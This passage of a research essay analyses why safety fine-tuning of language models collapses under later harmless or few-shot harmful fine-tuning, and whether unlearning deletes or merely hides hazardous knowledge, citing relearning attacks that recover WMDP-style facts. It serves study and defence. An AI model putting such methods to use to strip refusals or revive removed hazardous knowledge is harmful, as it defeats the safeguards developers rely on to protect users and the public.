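The quick repair of lost refusals is ambiguous too. Llama models that lost their refusals after full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples regained them with 50 safety examples, but still scored only 28% to 33% on MMLU. If models that weak can learn to refuse from 50 examples, refusing may just be easy to learn.

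Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, included a control without safety training. They trained copies of the Llama-2-7B base model on the same 52,000 chat conversations, mixed with different numbers of safe replies to harmful requests. Then they trained each copy on harmless data. The percentages are the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer:

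| Safety examples | Before further training | After Alpaca | After summaries of dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

After training on Alpaca, the model given 1,000 safety examples produced harmful answers about as often as the control, which had been given none. The model given all 7,774 still produced far fewer than the control, so part of its safety training had survived. In the larger Llama-2-13B, 5,000 safety examples gave no benefit after Alpaca training (53.3% harmful answers, against 49.7% for the control), but 7,774 still reduced harmful answers (38.0%).

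### How much of the loss comes from the settings?

Guo and colleagues used harsh training settings. Their learning rate was 2.5 times the official recommendation for Llama-2, which Qi, Zeng and colleagues had followed, and their batches held 20 examples instead of 128. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues' pass through Alpaca took roughly 400 steps, yet Llama-2 kept far more of its refusals than the model Guo and colleagues trained for 25 steps. The models and judges differed, but Qi, Zeng and colleagues had also found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to the same model.

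Kim, Kwak and colleagues (*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, 2025) argue that poor training settings often cause the loss of refusals, and that usefulness and safety need not conflict. They cut the share of unsafe replies from 16% to about 5%, while keeping the models just as useful, by carefully choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps. They identified unsafe replies by matching keywords, which can misclassify a refusal phrased in unusual words.

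Judge models make mistakes as well, especially when a reply makes no sense. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, used LoRA to train four chat models on tasks with checkable answers. For each task they chose the version with the highest accuracy, as a practical user would. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, then judged the replies to 1,840 safety questions and rated these shares harmful:

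| Model | Before | School maths | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

Llama-3.1-8B stayed within 3 points of where it started, and Qwen3-4B mostly became safer. The two large increases come from the multiple-choice task, which taught the Qwen models to reply with a single letter, even to safety questions. Llama Guard rated many of these letters unsafe, although a single letter is of little use to someone seeking harmful instructions.

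The result also depended on which safety questions were used. After training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful replies than before on one set and more on another.

Alpaca teaches models to write ordinary prose, so single-letter replies are unlikely to explain the results of Guo and colleagues. However, they measured the models' knowledge but not their coherence, and some models performed poorly after 5,000 examples. They also tested models on StrongReject, a different set of harmful requests. The original Llama chat model resisted 44.8% of these requests, and the version with 10,000 extra safety examples resisted 90.5%. After Alpaca training, that version still resisted 47.0%. By this test, Alpaca training removed the extra safety but left the model no worse than the original.

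Harsh training settings and unreliable judges probably explain much of the reported loss of refusals. They probably don't explain all of it, because Llama lost many refusals in the LoRA run with 5,000 examples, which left its knowledge nearly intact.

### Does it matter which harmless data?

Some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others. *What Is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) traced this effect to examples that change a model's weights in much the same way as harmful ones. *Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) similarly attributed it to a small number of outliers.

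The choice of training examples can make a large difference. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored the harmfulness of Llama-3.2-3B from 1 to 5. The score rose from 1.11 to 1.76 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples, and to 3.70 after training on the 100 examples that the 2024 method ranked as most damaging. With LoRA, however, the top-ranked examples were no more damaging than random ones, scoring 1.18 compared with 1.31.

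In the matrix memory, we can write down what it means for a harmless example to conflict with a refusal. Training on a harmless example with key kⱼ changes the matrix by a multiple of (vⱼ − v̄ⱼ)kⱼᵀ. Training on a refusal r to a harmful request with key kₕ changes it by a multiple of (r − v̄ₕ)kₕᵀ. The inner product of these two changes is

(vⱼ − v̄ⱼ)·(r − v̄ₕ) × (kⱼ·kₕ)

If this is negative, the harmless example undoes some of the refusal training. Similar requests therefore conflict only if the changes to their replies point in opposite directions.

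Guo and colleagues tested whether the loss requires such conflict. They trained three Llama models on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, as measured by each of the two published methods. The models still answered 53% to 71% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. Selecting examples with the first method reduced the damage to the original chat model by about a third. With the second method, one of the models did worse than it did with random examples.

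Conflict therefore seems to increase the loss of refusals without causing most of it. But even the least conflicting examples in Alpaca may conflict a little, and that may be enough to undo refusals with settings this harsh.

Hsiung and colleagues tested the effect of similarity by choosing safety examples that either resembled the later harmless data or didn't. With 5,000 safety examples, models trained on the dissimilar ones gave harmful answers 3 to 10 percentage points less often after the harmless training than models trained on the similar ones. Their rate of harmful answers still rose from 7–10% to at least 36%, so the effect of similarity was small compared with the overall loss of refusals.

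Similarity among the new examples had a larger effect than their similarity to harmful data. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 56.3% of requests after training on 100 harmless examples that resembled one another, and to 40.7% after training on 100 that resembled harmful data. This fits the matrix memory, in which the effects of similar examples add up while those of varied examples partly cancel.

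### Does training curve towards the refusals?

One might expect unrelated training to miss the weights that matter for refusals, because a model has so many weights. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights, and its refusals are sensitive to changes in 100 directions in the space of those weights. A change in a random direction would have about one part in 80 million of its squared length in those directions.

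Springer, Lee and colleagues argue that training reaches them anyway because it follows a curved path. A small example shows how. Take two weights, x and y, that both start at zero, and suppose that refusals depend only on y. Let the new task have the loss

L = −x − xy

At the start, the slope with respect to y is zero, so training changes only x. As x grows, the slope with respect to y becomes −x, and training starts to increase y too. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2. If the harm to refusals is proportional to the square of y, it grows as t⁴, so training for twice as long does 16 times the harm.

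The general argument has the same form:

1. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the harm to refusals is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly a change in each direction affects the model's predictions on safety data. Springer, Lee and colleagues assume that only a few directions have a large effect.
2. They assume that the first training step nearly misses these sensitive directions.
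3. As the weights move, the slope of the new task's loss changes. They assume that this change has a part of at least size γ in the sensitive directions, where γ already allows for how sensitive each direction is. The movement in those directions then grows at least as fast as γt²/2, apart from smaller terms.
4. Half the square of that movement gives harm of at least about γ²t⁴/8.

The third step assumes that training on ordinary tasks turns towards the sensitive directions, which is the claim we would most like to see demonstrated. Springer, Lee and colleagues did not measure γ in a language model, because they think the calculation would take too much compute.

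The proof also assumes that the model starts with perfectly trained refusals, so any movement in a sensitive direction does harm. According to the paper, a weaker condition would be enough. But in real models, further training can also make refusals more common, as it did when Llama was trained on 100 examples with LoRA. So the conclusion that the damage is inevitable holds only for models and tasks that meet the proof's conditions.

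The law applies only early in training, and only when the first step doesn't move along the sensitive directions. If the first step does move along them, harm grows as t² from the start, even if the path doesn't curve. This may be the more common case. Ponkshe and colleagues found no directions used only for safety, and if ordinary abilities share the sensitive directions, ordinary training is likely to move along them immediately.

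The experiments in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* confirm that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They also test an overlap score, which measures how much of a weight change lies in those directions. The score mostly separated the more damaging datasets from the others when training changed all the weights, but not when it used LoRA. Springer, Lee and colleagues did not track the harm over time, so the predicted fourth-power growth remains untested.

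They offer the law as an explanation of why refusals can collapse so suddenly, but a steady loss of margin would have the same effect. Suppose a refusal has only one competitor, and its lead shrinks by 1 at a time:

| Lead of the refusal | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of refusing | 99.3% | 98.2% | 95.3% | 88.1% | 73.1% | 50.0% | 26.9% |

The first three reductions lower the chance of refusing by 11 points, and the next three lower it by 61.

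### Sharp or flat?

Springer, Lee and colleagues describe the region around a safety-trained model's weights as sharply curved, so small changes to the weights do a lot of harm. Guo and colleagues measured this region as flat. The disagreement looks odd because both groups used the Fisher matrix.

They do agree that sensitivity is concentrated. Guo and colleagues measured the 64 most sensitive directions in each matrix and found that the top one accounted for 49% of their total sensitivity for refusals and 27% for a set of science questions. But the absolute sensitivity was small. Extra safety training had lowered the sensitivity of refusals about a hundredfold in most layers.

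The update formula suggests that much of this flatness may reflect how confident the model is in refusing. Guo and colleagues calculated the Fisher matrix from the slope of the log probability of refusals. In the matrix memory, that slope is proportional to r − v̄, which shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely. If the probability of refusing rises from 90% to 99%, the slope falls tenfold, and its square, which appears in the Fisher matrix, falls a hundredfold.

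After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the sensitivity of one matrix in the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for the science questions. Guo and colleagues treat this sharpening as the reason refusals break. But confidence could also explain part of it, since a fall in the probability of refusing would raise the sensitivity by itself. The sharpening may therefore be a result of the lost refusals. Lower confidence can't explain everything, because sensitivity in the middle layers fell further during the same training, so the measurement may still help show where the change took place.

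The first small losses of margin hardly affect a confident refusal, as the table above shows, but further losses eventually make it fail abruptly. The small early effect is therefore little guide to how much more margin can be lost before the refusal fails.

The effect of further training on safety also depends on the direction in which the weights change. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving a model's weights along the line between its unaligned and aligned versions preserved safety, while moving them at right angles to it quickly harmed safety. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that further training preserves the shape of the loss for harmful content, and concludes that safety behaviour has shifted to less influential weights. That would fit suppression, but the shape of the loss is indirect evidence of what the weights store.

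### Does pretraining pull the model back?

A model sees far more text in pretraining than in safety training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* argues that this imbalance makes safety training easy to reverse. The argument relies on the fact that a model that predicts a text better can also compress it further, because a suitable code can store a token to which the model gives probability p in about −log₂ p bits.

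The paper's theorem applies to a model of limited size that compresses a large dataset (pretraining), a small one (safety training) and a still smaller one (later training). As the third dataset grows, the model compresses the safety data less well. The rate of this change is proportional to the rate for the pretraining data, multiplied by the ratio of the pretraining data's size to the safety data's size. The paper compares the datasets to springs joined end to end, where a larger dataset is a stiffer spring and so stretches less under the same force.

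With 15 trillion tokens of pretraining and 2 million tokens of safety data, the ratio would be 7.5 million. Exam scores don't measure compression, but nothing in the results of Guo and colleagues suggests a gap that large. Their harshest training eventually removed most of Llama's exam knowledge too.

A more basic problem with using the theorem to explain later training is that it treats the model as compressing all three datasets together. A real model trains on them one after another, and during training on Alpaca, the loss doesn't include the pretraining data. The theorem ignores this order, so its result would be the same if safety training had come first.

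The experiments in *Language Models Resist Alignment* are more persuasive than the theorem. With further training, the aligned behaviour weakened quickly until the model was close to its pretrained behaviour, and then much more slowly. The newer results show a similar pattern. In the Guo experiment, Llama lost most of its refusals within 100 examples and no more after 5,000. The model that Hsiung and colleagues trained on 1,000 safety examples returned to the level of the control.

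But the paper also reports that models with more alignment training revert to their earlier behavior faster when researchers train them in the opposite direction. When the later data was harmless, the models trained on more safety examples kept their refusals better.

If safety training left the compliant reply in the weights, the model will comply again as soon as that reply becomes more likely than the refusal. This doesn't require the pretraining data to draw the model back to its earlier behaviour.

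### What the overlap formula gets right and wrong

Harmless data such as Alpaca can still change a chat model because it teaches a style as well as compliance. An older OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's replies, and a newer chat model would often word them differently. If the data taught only compliance with harmless instructions, the update formula would predict no damage, because a chat model already complies and a step that trains a model to do what it already does is close to zero.

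Suppose the chat model has three ways to open its reply to a harmless instruction: its usual friendly opening (89% likely), a direct answer in Alpaca's style (10%) and a refusal (1%). Suppose also that these are represented by vectors at right angles to each other. Four training steps of size 1 on the direct answer raise its score by 2.0 and lower the friendly opening's score by 2.0. The refusal's score falls by only 0.05, because it was already unlikely.

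For a harmful request whose key has an overlap of 0.6 with the harmless one, the direct answer's score rises by 1.2 and the refusal's falls by 0.03. If the refusal led by 1 before, it is now behind, even though its own score has hardly changed. Guo and colleagues saw this pattern with the logit lens, where the refusal signal survived but compliance outweighed it.

The formula also gives a reason why refusals would fail before facts. If all the new examples favour the same kind of opening, their effects on a harmful request can add up, so 100 examples can have up to 100 times the effect of one. Their effects on an unrelated fact partly cancel, so 100 examples have only about 10 times the effect of one. The forgetting law of Kaplan and colleagues assumes that new answers are unrelated, so it would underestimate the danger to refusals.

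The same reasoning implies that retraining can restore refusals quickly. Refusals share a value and harmful requests have similar keys, so training on a few new refusals can restore many others. The first training steps are also large, because by then the model gives refusals a low probability.

The formula does less well at predicting which data will undo refusals. It implies that examples with little overlap should leave refusals intact. This came close to holding for the small Llama model from the first section, which kept nearly all its refusals after training on school mathematics but only about half of them after Alpaca. Springer, Lee and colleagues also found mathematics less damaging than random Alpaca examples for Llama-3.2-3B, but more damaging for Qwen3-1.7B. The similarity that Hsiung and colleagues measured changed the outcome by only a few points.

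Perhaps no chat data is truly dissimilar, because every example shares the same markers and the same basic situation, in which a user asks and the model replies. Kaplan and colleagues could compare city-like names with random identifiers, but none of these studies had an equally clean contrast for refusals.

The example above also depends on the margin being small. Four steps would not overturn a refusal that leads by 5, and real training must overturn many refusals that looked secure. To test the account, we would have to measure each refusal's margin and overlap with the new data before training, then check whether these predict which refusals disappear.

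Finally, the formula treats keys as fixed. In a deep network, a signal passes through each layer's weights in turn, so changing one layer alters the slopes in the others, as happened with x and y. The curved path that Springer, Lee and colleagues describe may therefore be real even if the fourth-power law is wrong.

### Why doesn't the model lose its oldest memories first?

Some memories keep recent items best. In Parisi's bounded network, for example, new patterns gradually erase the oldest ones. Because pretraining comes before safety training, a chat model that worked this way would lose its general knowledge first and its refusals last, which is the opposite of what happens when later training undoes refusals.

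Later training undoes refusals partly because ordinary data keeps repeating what the model learned in pretraining. Alpaca examples use grammar and common knowledge throughout, but they give the model no practice in refusing harmful requests. Suppose each new example weakens everything stored earlier by 1%. After 100 examples, an item that never recurs retains 37% of its strength. An item that recurs once every 20 examples, gaining 1 unit of strength each time, eventually cycles between about 4.5 and 5.5 units, however long ago the memory first stored it. Mézard and colleagues found the same effect for recurring patterns.

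Rare facts get little such practice. On this account they should disappear sooner than common ones, even though both date from pretraining.

Repetition during pretraining also builds up margins, but slowly. In the matrix memory with two replies at right angles, each update shrinks as the correct reply becomes more likely. After T steps of size 1, the margin is only about ln(2T), which is 7.6 for a thousand steps and 14.5 for a million. The difference can still decide what survives, because crosstalk of 10 would reverse the smaller margin but not the larger one.

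Safety training also repeats refusals thousands of times, so repetition can't be the only difference between refusals and facts. Before safety training, the model's most likely reply to a harmful request was usually to comply, and safety training has to make refusal more likely than that. No wrong answer competes that strongly with Paris as the capital of France, and nothing in Alpaca makes Lyon a more likely answer. But almost every example in Alpaca further trains the model to answer what the user asks.

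If this is right, whether refusals or knowledge degrade first should depend on the later data. Training on text that neither repeats common knowledge nor answers a user's request, such as long lists of invented codes, should damage knowledge before refusals.

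## Does unlearning delete knowledge or hide it?

Safety training trains a model to reply differently, but may leave the knowledge behind its old replies untouched. Unlearning is supposed to remove the knowledge itself. If even unlearning mostly hides the knowledge it targets, we should expect safety training to erase very little.

### What the main methods do to a stored pair

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards. In the matrix memory, a step on a fact with key k and value v changes the matrix by

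ΔW = −η(v − v̄)kᵀ

Each step of gradient ascent subtracts some of the stored pair, as erasing requires. But v − v̄ is very small while the model gives the right answer a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. With two possible answers whose vectors are at right angles and steps of size 1, it takes more than 50 steps to lower the right answer from 99% to 50%, and only about three more to bring it close to 1%. The formula has no stopping point, so steps taken after the pair is gone can damage other abilities. Developers therefore often combine gradient ascent with ordinary training on text they want the model to retain, which is called gradient difference.

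Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows the process down. It adapts DPO by treating the unwanted text as a rejected reply with no preferred reply beside it. From the loss given in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, we can work out how strongly NPO weights each step compared with gradient ascent:

weight = 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β)

Here ρ is the text's current probability divided by its original probability. The weight starts at 1. With β = 0.1, it falls to about 0.02 once each token of a 100-token passage is 1.6 times less likely than before. NPO therefore nearly stops once the model is unlikely to write the passage, regardless of what knowledge remains in the model's parameters.

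Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets a model's internal activity rather than its answers. On unwanted text, it trains some layers to move their activity towards a fixed random vector, and on other text it tries to keep the activity unchanged. For unwanted text, later layers then receive a meaningless key, so a key-value pair stored in them can remain intact but no longer be retrieved.

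Even gradient ascent may hide a fact in a deep network rather than delete it, because changing one layer can lower the answer's score while another layer still stores the fact. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) calls layers that hide a fact this way "cover layers".

### Bringing back facts by retraining on others

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning by gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Their datasets included twentieth-century events paired with their years, subject areas from MMLU, and WMDP, a collection of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. After unlearning, they retrained the model on 628 of the unlearned facts and tested it on 157 others.

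On all three sets, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for every method, as long as the unlearning had done little harm to other abilities. The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four options already scores 25%. But if the original model scores 65%, then 88% of that is 57%, which is still about 80% of its accuracy above chance, so most of the knowledge had been hidden rather than deleted.

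Deeb and Roger retrained the model on facts that were independent of the held-out ones, so its held-out answers are very unlikely to have come from the retraining. Retraining on the same facts might have taught the answers again, so it could not have shown that the knowledge survived unlearning. Using independent facts also allowed a more thorough test, with hundreds of facts for retraining. A test that retrains on related facts has to use very few to avoid giving the answers away.

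In the matrix memory, retraining on some unlearned facts can bring back others. Suppose each key contains a shared part s, and unlearning has added a term gsᵀ, where g is a nonsense answer that outscores all the right ones. Retraining on some of the facts lowers g's score for their keys. The other keys also contain s, so g's score falls for them too, and their old answers score highest again.

Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, retraining restored high accuracy on the removed years. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) likewise notes that once accuracy has reached chance, the probability of writing an unwanted answer can keep falling without making the removal harder to reverse.

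### Are facts from fine-tuning easier to delete?

The results differed for facts that Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning. Models recovered most of the invented birthdays after RMU, but regained less than 35% of the original accuracy after the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly every birthday, the regained accuracy was at most about 35%, hardly better than that of the control that had never learned them.

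Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. The memory model suggests a related explanation. A famous date appears in many wordings in pretraining data, so a language model may store it under many keys, while fine-tuning stores a birthday under only a few. Unlearning at a few keys could then remove the birthday but miss most copies of the date. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

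This difference doesn't always hold, however. When Guo, Wen and colleagues repeated the birthday test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent lowered accuracy to 23.5% and retraining raised it to 87.2%. After gradient difference, retraining raised accuracy from 64.9% to 80.2%. The gradient-difference model had forgotten much less before retraining, so the comparison with Deeb and Roger is loose, but the gradient-ascent result shows that unlearning can hide fine-tuned facts too. The safer conclusion is that success on invented facts may not carry over to facts from pretraining.

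### Why unrelated text can revive what was removed

Removed material can return even when the new training data contains none of it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, call this benign relearning. They made a model forget text about Harry Potter and then trained it on passages from the books that never mentioned Hermione Granger. The model could then supply her name again. In this test and a similar one with invented authors, more than 70% of the missing names and titles came back after light unlearning, and fewer came back after more extensive unlearning.

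*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that when further training revives unlearned knowledge, the sentence form of the training text matters more than its topic. An earlier benchmark had reported that text on closer topics revived more, but it gave some datasets more training steps than others. With equal steps, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared. Latin filler text revived knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as passages about him did.

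They then tested the effects of topic and form separately. A Llama-2 model had learned facts about 200 invented authors, and they made it forget ten of them. They then trained it further on one of two sets of questions. One set contained other questions about those ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same form as the questions whose answers the model had forgotten. In one comparison, after 23 training steps, the model gave 80% of the forgotten names if it had trained on questions of the same form, and none if it had trained on questions about the same authors. With only ten authors, each name counts for about 10 points, but the same pattern appeared with three unlearning methods.

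Unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard opening of the answer. When Yoon and colleagues supplied that opening, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. When they repeated the unlearning with questions reworded in many ways, supplying the opening produced 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none later.

### Does key overlap explain it?

Key overlap could explain this. Questions of the same form should have similar keys, so a change that hides the answer to one also affects the others, and so does undoing that change. Yoon and colleagues found that the model's internal activity on the forgotten questions was indeed much closer to its activity on questions of the same form than to its activity on questions about the same authors.

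They also found that training on each of the two sets of same-form questions pushed the weights in a similar direction. This is weaker evidence for the explanation because, for small steps, it is nearly equivalent to training on one set affecting the other. This similarity also reflects more than the keys, because name questions look alike and so do the beginnings of their answers.

Another of their experiments gives some support to the idea of overlap. They made a model forget a few paragraphs of a biochemistry review and then trained it on one of two kinds of nonsense. The first kept the sentences of the forgotten paragraphs but replaced the key terms, so that an enzyme acted on a "meadow lattice". The second copied the form of the test questions. Training on the first kind restored almost all the forgotten information after about 24 steps, while training on the second restored much less.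 This makes sense if unlearning stores the block under keys from the text it trained on, because new text then has to resemble that text to remove the block. But the nonsense paragraphs still contained the enzyme's name, and the test used only a few questions.

Sentence form can't be the only source of overlap. Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts with city-like names damaged old facts far more than new facts with random identifiers did, although the new facts differed only in the names. I think overlap is the best explanation of both results, but nobody has shown that overlaps measured before retraining predict which individual facts return.

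### Which changes last?

If later training reverses a change only where its keys overlap with the old ones, where a change sits in the weights should matter more than its size. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distance Is Not Enough* by scoring each unlearned model. The score is high when unlearning has changed weights that matter more for the forgotten text than for the retained text. A weight counts as important for the forgotten text if it is large and its input is more active on that text.

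Chen and colleagues compared 30 unlearned versions of two small Llama models, produced by five methods. The rank correlation between their score and how much forgotten text returned was −0.78, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery. Recovery correlated less strongly with the total distance the weights had moved, at −0.36. Without the method they had designed around their score, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

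The reason is that a training step changes each weight in proportion to the activity of its input. If that input is inactive on the new data, the weight doesn't change, and an edit to it survives. This is key overlap applied to individual weights. The edit is less protected if the new data includes some of the forgotten material, which activates those inputs, but the correlations above come from that harder case. However, the score is much better at separating pruning (setting weights to zero) from ordinary unlearning than at ranking the ordinary methods against each other.

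Chen and colleagues' own method prunes weights that matter mainly for the text to be forgotten. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, pruning lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, removing only about half of the accuracy above chance. Further training on retained data did not restore the lost accuracy, leaving it at 41.7%. The method also lowered the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%.

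*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* locates durable changes in the model's internal activity. The paper ranks the directions in which activity varies across the unwanted text. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and reflect what the examples have in common. Unlearning mostly shifts activity along these, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of the shift there. In a simplified model, the share of the shift that T steps of retraining reverse is about

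1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time retraining has reversed 90% of the shift along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second. The paper therefore designs an unlearning method that leaves the dominant directions out and works on the minor ones.

### Erasing concepts from embeddings

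Most unlearning methods edit the feed-forward layers, but some of what a model knows may already be in its embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) split these vectors into features that small groups of tokens share, then subtract the features that belong to a chosen concept. After one such edit, combined with changes to the feed-forward layers, a model no longer recognised Harry Potter but could still describe Prince Harry.

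They tested 18 concepts and then fine-tuned the edited models on paragraphs about each one. The scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are averages on multiple-choice questions, which the original model answered with 84.4% accuracy. CRISP is a method that suppresses features found in the feed-forward layers:

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU and embedding edit | 22.2% | 47% |
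| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP and embedding edit | 26.9% | 52% |
| Direct edits to feed-forward layers and embeddings | 29.1% | 35% |

The two RMU models scored equally low before relearning, so a low score after unlearning is a poor predictor of how much knowledge will return. The last method gave the most durable result but lowered accuracy on similar topics from 92.4% to 76.4%. Embedding edits reduced relearning less on Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, where it fell from 56% to 47% for RMU.

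If we view the model as an associative memory, editing a token's embedding changes the key. A pair stored in a later layer could remain there even though the edited token no longer retrieves it. Suslik and colleagues note that editing English tokens wouldn't suppress the same concept when it is expressed in another language. If a question in French still retrieved the answer, the edit would have hidden the knowledge from English questions without deleting it.

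### Does any method pass Deeb and Roger's test?

The embedding results don't settle this, because paragraphs about a concept may help a model answer questions about it. Researchers have checked two other methods by retraining models on some of the removed facts and testing them on others.

Guo, Wen and colleagues try to stop cover layers from forming. After a first round of unlearning, they take a block of layers that seems rich in unwanted knowledge and put it back into the original model. They freeze everything else and unlearn again. Because no other layer can change, the training has to work on the block itself. The minor-direction method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* builds on CIR, which filters the directions that most text shares out of each update. The table compares both with ordinary RMU:

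| Method | Removed facts | Original | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Years | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| RMU | Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| Block re-insertion | Years | 63.2% | 25.9% | 36.0% |
| Block re-insertion | WMDP, several fields | 65.6% | 29.2% | 38.8% |
| Minor directions with CIR | Years | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| Minor directions with CIR | Biology | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
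| Minor directions with CIR | Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Block re-insertion partly passes, since about a third of the accuracy above chance comes back. The minor-direction method comes close to a full pass. Its three results all fall between 18% and 32%, the range where pure guessing would usually score on a 157-question test like Deeb and Roger's. The method also left the MMLU score within about 1.5 points of the original.

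But the minor-direction method could pass this test without deleting anything, because the test may miss facts that are each blocked separately. The method moves its changes away from what the facts share and towards what is specific to each. In the earlier example, it would replace the single block gsᵀ with a different block for every fact. Retraining on four-fifths of the facts would then leave the blocks on the remaining fifth in place, whether or not the old answers were still behind them. The result shows that the removal resists this kind of retraining, which may be all a developer needs, but it doesn't show that the facts are gone.

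*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports a method whose removed knowledge did not return after further training on retained data. That training included none of the removed facts, so it is a weaker test of whether the knowledge was deleted or only blocked than training on some of those facts would be.

### Could the recovered knowledge be new?

These models may be learning quickly instead of remembering. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested image classifiers trained from scratch without one of ten classes. The classifiers scored 0% on the missing class at first, but 12% to 54% after a relearning procedure, although they had no memory of it to recover. Retraining can also teach language models something new. In the tests by Guo, Wen and colleagues, one unlearned model reached 68.3% on the years after retraining, while the original model scored 63.2%.

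This is why Deeb and Roger compare each unlearned model with the original after the same retraining. Other teams use a control that never had the knowledge. Yoon and colleagues applied their further training to a model that had never been trained on the ten authors, and it never produced any of the authors' names. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies databases of linked facts, counts only the recovery beyond that of a model retrained without the deleted facts, because that control regains some of them from clues in the remaining facts.

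Some tests avoid the problem because they involve no further training. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, gave unlearned Llama models a second try at the WMDP biology questions they had got wrong, with the first answer ruled out. Guessing among the three remaining options would score 33%. The model treated with gradient ascent scored 67.5%, and the one treated with NPO scored 60.3%. Their weights hadn't changed between the two tries, so the knowledge must already have been there. The model treated with RMU scored only 36.8%, even though retraining recovers much of what RMU hides. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an intervention that changed a model's internal activity but not its weights, and restored accuracy on the biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

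Retraining may well work partly by repairing a shared skill, such as answering multiple-choice questions. But even if that were all it did, it wouldn't support the claim that unlearning deletes facts. A model can't get the year of an event from skill at answering questions alone, so if repairing the skill is enough to bring the year back, the year was still in the weights.

### From facts to refusals

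Yoon and colleagues made the comparison closest to safety training. They trained some models to decline questions about the ten authors, using either ordinary examples or DPO, and used gradient ascent or NPO to make others unlearn the names. The models trained to decline stopped giving the names sooner. But after a few steps of training on questions of the same form, they gave nearly all the names again, while the unlearned models consistently recovered fewer. So training a model to decline hid the names even less securely than unlearning did. The experiment is a small-scale imitation of safety training, because the names were invented and added by fine-tuning.

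The results on facts should carry over well to the knowledge needed to answer a refused request. Safety training isn't designed to delete that knowledge, and methods that are designed to delete knowledge mostly fail. The ten harmful examples that undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals work rather like Deeb and Roger's retraining. Ten examples can't contain the answers to hundreds of varied requests, so most of the knowledge in those answers must already have been in the model.

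Whether training deletes the habit of complying or refusing is a separate question. Deeb and Roger's test needs items that reveal nothing about each other, which is why they say it can't cover general abilities such as coding. Refusals don't meet this requirement either, because learning to refuse one harmful request helps a model refuse the next. The test therefore can't show whether lost refusals are still in the weights.

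## Can safety training be made to last, and what does that show?

Attempts to make refusals last also provide evidence about how a model stores them, because each method is based on an assumption about why refusals are lost. If interference from later training undoes them, it should help to mix old refusal examples into that training or limit how much it changes the weights. If safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, a model that never learned that knowledge should stay safe for longer.

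### Replay and restricted updates

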